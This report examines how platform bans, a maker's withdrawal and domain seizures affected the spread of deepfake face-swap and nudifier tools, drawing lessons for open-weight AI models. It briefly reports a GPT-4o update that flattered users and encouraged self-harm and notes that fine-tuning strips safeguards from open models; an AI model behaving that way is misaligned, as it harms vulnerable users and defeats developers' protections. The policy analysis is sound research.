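# What bans on face-swap software and forums show about stopping the spread of open AI models

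## Face-swap software, model files and how copies spread

Face-swap software replaces one person's face with another's in images or video. People had long done this by hand with photo editors, but in autumn 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" released a program that did it with a neural network. The username, also the name of the forum r/deepfakes, became the common word for the results. *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2019 count in which 96% of deepfakes online were pornographic videos of people who had not agreed to appear in them, nearly all of them women. Sexual images of a real person that others make or share without consent, including synthetic ones, are usually called nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII).

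Since 2018, large platforms have removed forums, code and model files that people used to make face-swapped images. These removals bear on the wider policy question of how far anyone can limit the spread of an AI model once its files are public. The answer depends largely on the kind of file, because programs, trained models and small add-ons to models differ greatly in size and in what else a user needs to make them work.

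### How the first programs swapped a face

The original program used an autoencoder, a neural network with two halves. An encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and a decoder tries to rebuild the picture from that list. During training, the program compares each rebuilt picture with the original and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. *MesoNet* (Afchar, Nozick and colleagues, 2018) described a version that compressed colour images of 64 by 64 pixels from 12,288 values to 1,024 values each.

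An autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild its input. *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (2020) describes the Reddit user's network as a version with one encoder and two decoders. To put B's face on A's body, someone using the program gathers cropped, aligned pictures of both faces. The program trains the encoder with one decoder to rebuild A's face, and the same encoder with the other decoder to rebuild B's. After training, a frame of A goes through the shared encoder and then through B's decoder, which produces the swapped face. The program pastes this face back into the frame and moves on to the next one.

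The swap works because the same encoder has to encode both people's faces. Afchar and colleagues' intuitive explanation is that the encoder learns to record what varies from picture to picture in either face, such as lighting, head position and expression, while each decoder learns the fixed features of one person's face. When B's decoder is given an encoded picture of A, it therefore draws B with A's expression and lighting. A list of 1,024 numbers is too short to hold fine detail, so early results were often blurry. A longer list makes the picture sharper but also carries over A's features, so the output begins to look like A again.

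Users had to do most of the work themselves. They needed many pictures of two people, enough skill to get the software running, a good graphics card, and patience. A small community soon turned the original script into an application with an ordinary interface, which required less skill, but users still had to train the model. According to Afchar and colleagues, training took several days on conventional processors and worked for only two particular faces at a time. *OGAN* (2020) gives a similar figure for one of the popular free programs, several days on high-end graphics cards. In December 2019 Daily Dot (2019) reported that Timothy B. Lee, a technology reporter, had merged Mark Zuckerberg with a *Star Trek* character. Lee collected hours of video and spent two weeks and several hundred dollars, and the result was less than perfect. One reporter's experience is weak evidence of what was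 typical, though it fits the other two accounts.

A network trained on A and B was of little use to someone who wanted to swap C and D. That person had to start the training again, so the code was the most useful thing to share. *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys later systems that do not depend on one pair of people. Some of them take a numerical description of a face from a face-recognition network and feed it into a general image generator, which can then draw a face that was not in its training data. With such a system, somebody does the expensive training once, and everyone who obtains the trained file can skip it.

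### Code, weights, fine-tunes and adapters

Code is text that tells a computer what to do. Weights are numbers, set during training, that store what a network has learned. Someone who has the code for a large model but not its weights would have to repeat the training, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for the leading models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. People often call such models "open source", but this is a loose use of the term because most developers who release weights don't release the training data or training code.

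A company that keeps a model's weights private can withdraw a version after releasing it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran on the company's own servers, and restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because the copies were already on other people's machines.

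Image generation shifted to open weights in August 2022 with Stable Diffusion, a model that turns a written description into a picture. Like other diffusion models, it is trained to remove noise added to images, and it makes a new image by starting from noise and removing it step by step, guided by the text. It can make pictures of almost anything, but probably not a accurate likeness of a particular private person, so a user who wants one trains it further on pictures of that person. The general model is called the base model, and the further-trained version is called a fine-tune. Fine-tuning can also disable a developer's safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically for this purpose, and they expect that enough data and training will overcome any model's safeguards.

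An ordinary fine-tune is as large as its base model, since the extra training may change every weight. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a way round this. Their method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the base model's weights alone and trains a small correction to them. A model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. For one such matrix W, the adapted version is

W' = W + BA

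where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. Multiplied together they give a correction of the same size as W, although the two hold far fewer numbers than W does. The width of B, which is also the height of A, is called the rank, and it limits how complicated the correction can be. At the start of training B contains only zeros, so the adapted model behaves exactly like the base, and it drifts away from the base as B and A change. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a new task needs only a simple correction. In their tests on GPT-3, a large language model, a rank of one or two was enough for matrices whose full rank was as high as 12,288.

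A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so together they hold 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. At two bytes per number, the full matrix takes up about 34 megabytes and the correction about a quarter of a megabyte. A LoRA adapter is the file that contains these small matrices for all the adapted parts of a model. For GPT-3, with a smaller rank and only some of the matrices adapted, Hu and colleagues cut the file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions would take up about 354 gigabytes, including the base model, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full fine-tunes.

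Adapters began as a way to save storage, but they also made it easy to copy a person's likeness. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examined adapters that depict real people and concluded that making one can take as few as 20 pictures, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and about 15 minutes, compared with Lee's two weeks. These figures come from uploaders' descriptions, a guide and a video tutorial. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues generated no images with the adapters, so they could not say how good a 15-minute likeness is. Even so, copying a likeness has almost certainly become faster.

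An adapter stores changes to a base model and doesn't work without it. If a website deletes an adapter that depicts one woman, the base model is still available, and anybody with 20 pictures of her can train a replacement. If the website deletes the base model instead, its adapters become useless to people who don't have the base model but keep working for everyone who has already downloaded it.

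### Repositories, forks and mirrors

Most public code sits in repositories, online folders that store files and the history of changes to them. GitHub, the largest host of repositories, has more than 100 million users, according to *Nuances and Challenges of Moderating a Code Collaboration Platform* (Tucker, Coogan and Pace, 2024). Widder and colleagues recount that the first leader of one face-swap project copied the algorithm from Reddit into a GitHub repository, and later leaders rewrote it.

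A fork is a copy of a repository that other people can develop separately. Forking is routine in open-source work and usually innocent. For example, a programmer may fork a project to add a feature that the original maintainers do not want. A mirror is an unchanged copy of a file or repository at another address. Mirrors are easier to remove than forks because a host can recognise them by hash matching, which compares fingerprints computed from the files' contents. A fork is harder to recognise because it soon differs from the original. A newly trained adapter of the same person is harder still, because it serves the same purpose as the deleted one but was not copied from it and has a different fingerprint.

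Hosts also have reasons to go slowly. Tucker and colleagues point out that removing one widely used piece of code can break many programs that depend on it. When GitHub disables a repository after a copyright complaint, it disables forks only after confirming that they contain the same material. That rule covers copyright, not sexual abuse, but it suggests how copies can stay online after the original is removed.

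Hugging Face and Civitai do for models roughly what GitHub does for code. Users upload weights and adapters with a description and labels, and others search, download and comment. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) found that 94% of the 232,164 items published on Civitai between November 2022 and January 2025 were adapters, and only 4% were models that could make images alone. They also note that these sites are unusual in offering tools that can make unlimited images. A moderator can see what is wrong with a photograph, but a model file is a set of numbers, so the moderator has to judge it by its name, its sample pictures and what people are likely to do with it.

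### Five things a ban might reduce

People who argue about whether bans work often have different effects in mind. A ban might reduce the number of copies, make copies harder to find, leave the tool with fewer users, slow its further development, or reduce the harm to victims. A ban that achieves one of these may not achieve the others.

The existence of copies is the hardest to change. A host can delete its own copies, but Casper and colleagues know of no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the ones they already have. One of the face-swap developers whom Widder and colleagues interviewed made the same point about code: if GitHub deleted it, "everyone would have it still on their computer". Nobody can count those private copies before or after a ban, so a search can show that a file has reappeared in public but not that it is gone.

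The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that nobody can recall released weights, but that removal by GitHub or Hugging Face puts up "a significant barrier to many casual malicious users". Both claims can be true, because a determined person will look for a mirror or ask someone who kept the file, while a person acting on impulse may give up when the first search fails. The barrier is plausible, but the report cites only one source for it and doesn't estimate how many people it stops. A fair test would measure what a newcomer with no contacts can still find and how long the search takes.

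Download counts are the usual proxy for the number of users, but a poor one. As Hawkins and colleagues note, one download can lead to any number of images, and the counts miss adapters shared in private groups. A ban makes the problem worse because the counter normally disappears with the page. Users may also move from a banned tool or site to another that serves the same purpose, which is called substitution. If a rival site gains as many visitors as the banned one loses, the ban has changed little except where people go.

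Further development depends on people, who can lose interest or lose touch with one another. The eleven members of a face-swap project who spoke to Widder and colleagues were mostly fatalistic about stopping the technology. Many thought that ending their own work would only delay it, since other programs existed and others would follow. But a moderator, asked about giving up the project's open-source status to control its use, said this would "kill the project" because it would bring in less free help and fewer ideas. That answer seems to conflict with the fatalism. If the work depends on volunteers who can find each other in the open, a ban that scatters them could slow it considerably. The ban would have less effect on a finished set of weights, which needs no maintainers to keep working as long as some program can still run it.

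Harm to victims is the reason for the bans, and it need not rise or fall with the other four. Victims of deepfake pornography suffer anxiety, illness and job loss, according to research that Widder and colleagues cite, and one person with an old copy of the software can cause that harm. But a ban that leaves every private copy in place could still spare many people if it deters enough casual users. Harm is rarely measured directly. Hawkins and colleagues doubt that good statistics on the images themselves will ever be available, because people make them on their own computers. Surveys come closer. One that Hawkins and colleagues quote found that 15% of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone associated with their school. Such a survey covers every tool at once, though, so even a clear fall in the number would be hard to attribute to any one ban.

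## Reddit's 2018 ban and the forum that replaced the subreddit

In December 2017, fans of the Reddit user "deepfakes" set up r/deepfakes, a subreddit, or forum, where they shared face-swapped pornography and helped one another with the software. It had nearly 90,000 subscribers by early February 2018, according to VICE's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018). Reddit removed it that month, about eight weeks after it opened. The forum that replaced it stayed online for seven years, which gives this ban an unusually long aftermath to study.

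### Two weeks of bans

Reddit did not store the videos. Members uploaded them to hosts such as Gfycat and Imgur and posted links on the subreddit, and some thought this would protect the subreddit. Other companies acted before Reddit. According to Sophos News (2018), the chat service Discord closed a group called "deepfakes" on Friday 26 January after Business Insider asked about it. Gfycat and Pornhub announced bans within hours of learning about the videos, according to VICE. Twitter suspended one account within hours of a question from a VICE reporter. On 7 February, The Next Web's *Twitter, Pornhub and other platforms ban AI-generated celebrity porn* (2018) reported that Twitter and Pornhub were banning such videos.

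On 7 February, after leaving VICE's questions unanswered for 12 days, Reddit published a new site-wide rule on "involuntary pornography" and removed r/deepfakes the same afternoon. It also removed older subreddits such as r/CelebFakes, where people had shared pornographic pictures made with Photoshop for years. It left up r/FakeApp, r/SFWdeepfakes and r/videofakes, three offshoots of r/deepfakes that carried no pornography.

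Reddit seems to have acted when it did because journalists were asking questions. One Reddit user, quoted in DW's *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn*, thought the company was reacting to "the attention on deepfakes" rather than to its own morals, and the episodes at Discord and Twitter fit that view. Press coverage had probably also helped the forum grow by bringing in many of its subscribers.

The ban removed a meeting place, a collection of links and a stock of technical advice, but the programs remained available, and VICE noted that newcomers could still find them easily.

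### The move to MrDeepFakes

Members had started looking for other places to gather before Reddit acted, and on the day of the ban VICE found them on new Discord channels and their own websites. An online timeline, *Deepfakes Chronologie*, records that many moved to a board on 8chan and a community on Voat, two lightly moderated sites. It is unclear how many went there. Voat shut down in December 2020.

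The lasting replacement was MrDeepFakes, a privately owned site that opened eight days after the ban. It had a section for watching sexual deepfakes, mostly of celebrities, and a forum for discussing how to make them. Many former members of r/deepfakes ended up there, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies that people use to make and spread AI-generated NCII. A few people can open a website, so the speed of the launch doesn't show how many of the 90,000 members moved to it.

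Some of the subreddit's users clearly did not move to the new forum. In August 2018, a member of that forum wrote that "the community lost a lot of its members" after the bans on Reddit and elsewhere. Another sexual deepfake site had just closed, and the member feared that the adult deepfake scene would not survive another setback.

In *Studying the Online Deepfake Community* (2023), Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues tried to measure the change. For the subreddit, they used Pushshift, an independent archive of Reddit posts, which held 1,256 threads from 14 December 2017 to 7 February 2018. For MrDeepFakes, they wrote a program that copied the text of about 26,000 public forum posts from February 2018 to August 2021. They counted posts per month on both forums and sorted the threads by topic. They also read 148 threads from the new forum's general discussion area and noted recurring opinions.

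Two to three years after the ban, the replacement forum, MrDeepFakes, was small but steady. From January 2020 to August 2021, it averaged 724.5 posts a month, with a low of 550 and a high of 953. That average was about 9.5% of the subreddit's activity in its busiest month, January 2018, which implies that the subreddit had roughly 7,600 posts that month.

### How good a measure is the 9.5%?

January 2018 was the subreddit's only full calendar month, and it fell during a wave of news coverage. A member of MrDeepFakes later insisted that 100,000 people had tuned in "BECAUSE of the media". Many people who join a forum during such a wave lose interest within weeks, even without a ban. The ban's effect should therefore be measured against the activity r/deepfakes would have had in 2020 if Reddit had left it alone. Nobody can know that number, but it would probably have been well below 7,600 posts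 a month. If so, the 9.5% figure overstates the ban's share of the drop.

Gaps in the archive bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Pushshift had kept the text of about 4,600 comments, but the comment counters on the archived threads add up to roughly 10,000. Timmerman and colleagues measured activity with the counters, which mostly avoids the problem of missing text. But the counters include only replies that existed when Pushshift copied each thread, and an unknown number of threads disappeared before it copied them. The true peak was therefore higher than the measured one, and MrDeepFakes kept less than 9.5% of it.

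A larger problem is that the count after the ban is incomplete. Timmerman and colleagues knew of several Discord groups, forums for particular face-swap programs, a subreddit for non-sexual deepfakes and a busy Telegram group that mainly served Russian speakers, but they counted none of these. They also left out the video half of MrDeepFakes. Sharing a new video on Reddit meant posting a link, which counted as activity, whereas a MrDeepFakes member could upload it to the video section without writing anything on the forum.

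The figure is fairly good evidence that public discussion in the main English-language venue fell sharply and stayed low for at least two years. It can't show whether people made or watched fewer deepfakes, because it only counts forum posts.

Studies of other communities make the drop in discussion more believable. There is a lot of research on deplatforming, the removal of a community or its members from a platform, and much of it is about Reddit. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) examined Reddit's 2015 ban of two hateful subreddits, r/fatpeoplehate and r/CoonTown. More of their members than expected stopped using Reddit. Those who stayed used much less hate speech, and it did not increase in the subreddits they moved to. This is good evidence that a ban can clean up the platform that imposes it, but the study did not cover what the departed members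 did elsewhere.

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) studied r/The_Donald and r/Incels after members moved from Reddit to independent websites. Both communities had fewer posts, active members and newcomers after the move. But those who moved from r/The_Donald also showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation. On this evidence, a ban tends to leave a smaller group with a higher proportion of committed members, because casual ones do not bother to follow.

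MrDeepFakes looked much like this in 2020, although a deepfake forum differs from a political one because its members also learn a skill. People on a political forum mostly want an audience, so they have much less reason to take part once they lose it. Someone who has learned to make deepfakes can go on making them alone.

### Distrust, technical help and paid work

The members who did move had learned to expect further bans. When one of them set up a Discord server for a face-swap program, others predicted that Discord would close it even if it carried nothing sexual. In June 2021, some had trouble reaching MrDeepFakes because their internet providers were blocking it. Members advised one another on hiding their identities, and the forum's leaders urged caution with journalists. Timmerman and colleagues met the same wariness when they advertised paid interviews on the forum. Their thread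 received more than 250 views, but only two people replied and one sat for an interview.

This distrust helped keep people on MrDeepFakes, since members saw it as the only safe place left. It also made the forum harder to study, so the known opinions are those of members willing to write in public.

Technical questions made up 42% of the forum's threads and 60% of its comments. Little help was available elsewhere. On Stack Overflow, the usual site for programming questions, Timmerman and colleagues found 15 questions about a leading face-swap program, six of them answered. The program's GitHub page sent users to MrDeepFakes. Someone who wanted to learn face-swapping for film effects could therefore end up on a site where 98.5% of the threads requesting deepfakes were for sexual ones. When a member complained that not everyone there made pornography, another replied that it was a porn site.

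Timmerman and colleagues blame the ban for this mixture. They argue that Reddit removed the technical advice along with the pornography, so members had to rebuild both and did so in the same place. They warn that a blanket ban on discussing a new tool may strengthen the uses it was meant to stop.

The history supports only part of that argument. r/deepfakes already mixed technical help with requests for pornography; 49% of its threads were technical and 18% asked for particular content. Reddit also left r/FakeApp and r/SFWdeepfakes open, so people with harmless interests could still discuss the tools there. Timmerman and colleagues leave open why so many users preferred MrDeepFakes. Fear of another ban may explain some of it. A simpler explanation is that the most experienced users were making pornography and beginners followed them.

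Paid requests are better evidence that things got worse. On r/deepfakes, Timmerman and colleagues found only 14 direct requests to buy a deepfake, about seven a month. On MrDeepFakes they found 453 paid-request threads from the forum's opening to August 2021, or about 11 a month. They report a 900% increase, but that figure compares the subreddit's monthly average with the forum's 70 threads in August 2021 alone, the last month in their data. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) counted 830 threads by November 2023, or about 14 a month after August 2021.

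By these totals, the trade roughly doubled rather than rising tenfold. Public threads show only part of it, because sellers usually replied by asking buyers to message them privately. The owners of MrDeepFakes had no reason to discourage commissions and gave them their own section, which Reddit probably would not have tolerated for long.

### Growth after 2021

Up to 2021, MrDeepFakes, the forum that replaced the subreddit, had a fraction of the subreddit's activity and showed no sign of catching up, so Reddit's ban could reasonably be seen as a partial success. The forum then grew quickly. By November 2023, according to Han and colleagues, it held about 43,000 videos depicting some 3,800 people, with more than 1.5 billion views in total. In July 2024 it was among the 10,000 most popular websites in the world.

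Posting on the forum hardly changed during this growth. Han and colleagues collected 43,350 forum posts, up from about 26,000 in August 2021. That is an increase of about 650 posts a month, slightly below the earlier average of 724.5. Members may have deleted some posts between the two counts, which would make the true rate higher, but there is no sign of a boom. Anyone still judging the ban by forum posts would have concluded that it was still working, even as the site's audience became enormous.

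Whether the replacement forum was larger than the subreddit depends on the measure. Its monthly posts never came close to the subreddit's peak. It had 611,000 public profiles, almost seven times the subreddit's 90,000 subscribers, but it had far longer to gain members, and many of the profiles belonged to people who never posted. Only about 1,880 people uploaded videos. For the people in the videos, a large audience is a serious harm in itself, even if only a small group produces the material.

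One reading of the growth is that the ban worked for about three years and then lost its effect. On this reading, the ban scattered the members and cut off the flow of newcomers from Reddit, but the members eventually regrouped and search engines led people to the new site.

But Han and colleagues found that Google searches for deepfakes also rose strongly from early 2021, just as uploads to MrDeepFakes increased. The tools were improving too. A forum moderator remarked that AI had made faking quicker and opened it to people with less time or skill. Better tools and wider interest would have increased the number of videos even if the ban had remained fully effective. They could also have produced the same growth if the ban had never had any lasting effect and the early programs had been too slow and difficult to attract many people.

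To separate these explanations, a researcher would need a similar, unbanned community with access to the same tools. Its growth after 2021 would show the effect of better tools and wider interest alone. No such community existed, because the large platforms all banned sexual deepfakes within the same two weeks. The subreddits that Reddit spared are a poor substitute, since they excluded the pornography that most visitors to MrDeepFakes wanted. The rise in searches suggests that wider interest caused much of the growth, because old Reddit users regrouping would barely affect worldwide search figures. But it doesn't show how much sooner the growth would have come without the ban.

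The 2017 study of hateful subreddits could not have detected such a delayed recovery, because it was published two years after the ban it examined and MrDeepFakes took three years to take off. Short studies of bans tend to record the disruption and miss what comes later, especially where the technology is still improving.

### The closure of May 2025

MrDeepFakes went offline in early May 2025. A notice on the site read, "A critical service provider has terminated service permanently." According to the notice, data loss had made it impossible to continue, the site would not return, and any site claiming to be a relaunch would be fake. 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* noted that nobody outside the site knew which provider had withdrawn or why.

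On 28 April, the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which set penalties for publishing NCII, including computer-generated images, and required websites to remove it on request. NPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) reported that the notice went up a week later. A provider may have decided that the customer was no longer worth the legal risk. However, CBS News found no clear link between the vote and the shutdown, and nobody seems to have established one since.

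Reporters were also investigating who ran the site. In January 2025 Der Spiegel said it had identified the person behind it as a 36-year-old hospital worker in Toronto. CBC News, Bellingcat and two Danish outlets, Politiken and Tjekdet, then published a joint investigation that named a Toronto-area hospital pharmacist as a key figure. By 13 May he was on leave from his job, according to CBC News' *GTA pharmacist allegedly behind deepfake porn site now on leave* (2025). Bellingcat writes that the site shut down permanently after its reporters approached him for comment. The timing doesn't prove what caused the shutdown, and the law, the reporters and the provider may all have contributed.

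Whatever the reason, losing one supplier ended a site that had outlasted seven years of bans elsewhere. The operators had escaped Reddit's rules by running their own website, but they still depended on other companies to keep it online. If they were telling the truth about the lost data, they also had no usable backup. An operator with better backups or a second supplier might have reopened within days.

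Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, told CBS News that the closure of MrDeepFakes was "a moment to celebrate". He called the site the "central node" of deepfake abuse. He expected its users to scatter to less mainstream places such as Telegram and find another home, but doubted that it would be as big or as prominent.

### Where the activity went

In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether activity rose elsewhere after the closure. They counted weekly posts on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and on two large pornography sites, which they call Website A and Website B to avoid advertising them. Their data run from November 2024 to the end of September 2025. They treated the House vote and the closure as one event because the two came only a week apart.

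A simple count before and after would be misleading, because a growing site has more posts every month anyway. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro therefore built what economists call a synthetic control, an estimate of how each deepfake section would have developed without the event. It is a weighted average of other pornographic sections on the same site. If Y is the number of posts in the deepfake section in a given week, and X₁, X₂ and so on are the numbers in the other sections, the estimated effect for that week is

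Y − (w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + …)

The weights w are never negative and add up to one. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro chose them so that the weighted average followed the deepfake section as closely as possible before the event. Any gap between the two afterwards is the estimated effect.

Such a gap can also open by chance. To check for this, the study repeated the calculation for each comparison section as if it were the one affected. The p-values below come from ranking the real result among these. A section with few usable comparisons cannot get a low p-value, however large its gap, and for 4chan the lowest possible value was 0.10.

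| Site and section | Average weekly posts above or below the estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 0.10 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | +737 | 0.04 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | +103 | 0.02 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | +17 | 0.54 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | −65 | 0.17 |

Activity rose clearly in three of the five sections and showed no statistically clear fall in the other two. Website A also gained about 111 more newly active contributors a week than the estimate. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure moved activity instead of reducing it. They compare this to the closure of two large sex-advertising sites after Congress passed anti-trafficking bills in 2018. They cite Zeng, Danaher and Smith (2022), who found that advertisements and visits to offshore sites increased within months.

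The increases look solid, but the evidence linking them to the closure of MrDeepFakes is much weaker. On Website A, posting began to rise above the estimate in mid-March, about seven weeks before the closure, so the closure cannot explain how the rise began. As Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest, users may have been choosing sites in response to the American bill's progress or to a 16 March deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act.

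There is also reason to doubt that the people posting requests on 4chan were displaced MrDeepFakes users. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read 1,000 opening posts from the requests board and found that 86% asked for synthetic sexual images. Most of the requests seemed to concern private individuals, such as the poster's girlfriend, wife, colleague or classmate, whereas MrDeepFakes presented itself as a celebrity site. Some of its users may have wanted both kinds of image, but someone who requests a sexual image of a colleague did not obviously come from a site for celebrity videos. Displaced viewers of those videos might have turned to the "Celebrities" or "Fakes" sections of Website B, but neither section showed a clear increase.

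Better tools could explain part of the rise here too. If image generators improved during 2025, posts would have increased in the deepfake sections but hardly at all in sections for ordinary photographs and films. The synthetic control removes only trends that all sections share, so it would count this increase as an effect of the closure.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also report that all three sites had more posts and contributors in about a year than MrDeepFakes had in its lifetime. This suggests that closing the best-known site would not remove most of the activity. The comparison is rough because the figures for MrDeepFakes date from November 2023 and mostly count finished videos, while a post on the other sites may be a single picture or, on 4chan, just a request. It also leaves out the audience, and nobody has published an estimate of how many of the 1.5 billion views moved elsewhere or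 whether the total fell.

No one has publicly traced the 43,000 videos from MrDeepFakes. Uploaders presumably kept many of their own, and paying customers could download copies, so most probably still exist. But they are no longer collected at one well-known address, and someone who first heard of MrDeepFakes in June 2025 could not go there and watch them.

Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) reports a study in which Sarah Morgan, Hany Farid and Sophie Nightingale checked 400 candidate web addresses in February and March and found 88 sites that hosted AI-generated NCII, including 38 devoted to it. This fits Ajder's prediction of a scattered community. The count does not include visitor numbers, so it cannot show whether any of the 38 has become as prominent as MrDeepFakes was.

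The 38 sites also depended on outside companies. Cloudflare was the hosting provider the researchers identified most often, Google was the most common supplier of security certificates and advertising, and Proton Mail was the most common email service. A decision by one of these companies could therefore affect several sites at once, although the sites' operators could look for other suppliers.

Governments have also begun seizing websites' domains. In June 2026 the US Justice Department took over domains that had published sexual deepfakes of women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). In September, Manhattan prosecutors seized the domains of 12 more sites, which had sold fake pornography of about 1,200 people. The case began when a woman who had found images of herself complained, according to Lane's *Manhattan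 DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites* (2026). District attorney Alvin Bragg called the companies that host such material "a very consequential place" to start. Nobody had been charged yet, and Bragg acknowledged that many other sites were still running.

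## DeepNude: an app withdrawn by its maker in 2019

When Reddit closed r/deepfakes in February 2018, the face-swap programs stayed available. In June 2019 the anonymous maker of DeepNude, who called himself Alberto, tried to withdraw the software itself. DeepNude was a nudifier, a tool that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Alberto took it off the market four days after its launch. Other people were selling copies by the following Monday, and within a month Alberto had sold the licence.

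DeepNude came already trained, whereas users of the early face-swap programs had to train a network for each pair of faces. According to *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman*, an article on VICE's technology site Motherboard, Alberto built the app on pix2pix, an open-source program that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released in 2017. Pix2pix learns to turn one kind of picture into another, such as a sketch into a photograph. It is a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates pictures, another learns to distinguish them from real ones, and both improve through the competition. Alberto said he trained his version on more than 10,000 nude photographs of women. Separate networks found the clothes, masked them, estimated the position of the body and drew the result.

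A user could make a fake nude from one photograph in about 30 seconds, but the app worked only on women. Motherboard's reporters tried it on dozens of pictures and found the results passable for a sharp, well-lit photograph of a woman in a bikini and poor for unusual angles or clothing.

### From launch to GitHub's removal

DeepNude's website opened on 23 June. The free version covered each picture with a large watermark, and a $50 version replaced it with a small "FAKE" stamp that anyone could crop out. Motherboard exposed the app on 26 June, and so many people tried to download it that the server crashed. The next day Alberto announced on Twitter that he was ending the project. Cole (2019), in *Creator of DeepNude, App That Undresses Photos of Women, Takes It Offline*, quoted him as saying he had expected only a few sales a month.

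By DeepNude's own figures, the site had 545,162 visits and 95,464 active users in June. In *The State of Deepfakes*, a report for the security company Deeptrace, Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019) thought that most of this activity came within about a day of the article. The coverage that led Alberto to withdraw the app therefore probably also brought in most of its users. Nobody outside the project checked the figures, and "active users" may not mean people who kept a working copy.

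Alberto promised to release no more versions and said nobody had permission to use the existing one. He also asked people not to share their copies, though he expected some would. BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down* reported that all buyers would get refunds, while DIGIT reported that the offer covered only those who had not yet activated the paid version.

On Monday 1 July, Discord removed a server that offered a version of the program for a $20 donation. Motherboard's *Discord Just Banned a Server Selling DeepNude* noted that the organisers were already planning a new website. A day later, The Register's *DeepNude's makers tried to deep-six their pervy AI app* (2019) described hundreds of people sharing cracked copies with the payment check disabled. Some copies contained malware, but others were better than the original because programmers had fixed bugs and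 removed the watermark. Another Discord server for the app had more than 20,000 members. Fossbytes' *DeepNude App Is Still Available On The Internet* cited The Verge's finding that copies were also circulating through Telegram channels, 4chan and YouTube video descriptions.

Meanwhile, programmers were reverse-engineering the app (working out its source code from the finished program) and posting the results on GitHub. The description of one repository called it a "work-in-progress open-source reimplementation of DeepNude". Another held the core algorithm without the user interface. GitHub removed several of these repositories, on 9 July according to a post on Cisco's blog. In *GitHub Bans Copies Of DeepNude, The App Used To Undresses Women*, Harin (2019) reported that one of them belonged to the app's creator, which would mean he was giving away the code less than two weeks after withdrawing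 the program. No other coverage from that month seems to confirm this.

GitHub acted under a rule against "sexually obscene" content. The rule banned pornography but explicitly did not ban all code related to sexuality, so GitHub had to extend a rule about what people post to what a program produces. The company told Motherboard that it investigates reports of abuse but does not proactively monitor what users upload. It did not adopt a rule better suited to such software until 2024.

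A host that acts only on reports will miss copies that nobody reports. On 15 July Poynter (2019) wrote that the code was still available on a popular hosting site, and in October Quartz found that versions still seemed to be on GitHub. Nobody appears to have counted the repositories before and after the removal, so the coverage shows that some survived or returned, but not what share GitHub removed.

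### Why the withdrawal failed

DeepNude ran offline on the user's own computer. It consisted of a 155-megabyte program and 2.1 gigabytes of additional files, according to The Next Web's *This repulsive app generates nudes from photos of clothed women* (2019). The Register identified the larger download as the trained model, split into three files. Replacing the model would have meant collecting thousands of photographs and retraining the networks.

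The app downloaded its weights from rented cloud storage after installation, and Alberto shut that storage off. Anyone who had saved only the installer then had a program that could not produce images. But everyone who had completed the installation had the weights on their hard drive, and the people sharing cracked copies included the weights. Alberto had also scrambled parts of the model, probably to stop other programs from using it. This was a weak defence because DeepNude itself had to undo the scrambling, so anyone who decompiled it could see how.

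DeepNude's maker could have ended the service on 27 June if he had kept the weights on his own server, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and sent users only the finished pictures.

The withdrawal probably still deterred some of the people who had tried to download the app out of curiosity. After 27 June a newcomer had to find a copy, trust that it was free of malware and sometimes pay a stranger in Bitcoin. However, a single Discord server had 20,000 members, which suggests that many people were willing to look for the app. Nobody measured how many people used it in July.

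Alberto's later conduct also makes DeepNude a poor test of what a determined developer could achieve by withdrawing an app. He had said in June that he did not want to make money this way, but on 19 July the app's creators sold it to an anonymous buyer for $30,000 through an online marketplace. The cracked copies were already circulating, so the sale did not cause the withdrawal to fail, but it may have helped later services, since the buyer presumably planned to use the app.

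### The Telegram bot

On 11 July 2019, two days after the GitHub removal, someone launched a nudifying bot on the messaging app Telegram. A user sent it a photograph of a woman in an ordinary chat message, and it sent back a fake nude. The processing ran on outside servers, so the bot worked on any smartphone. It was free, but users could pay from about $1.50 to remove the watermark and skip the queue.

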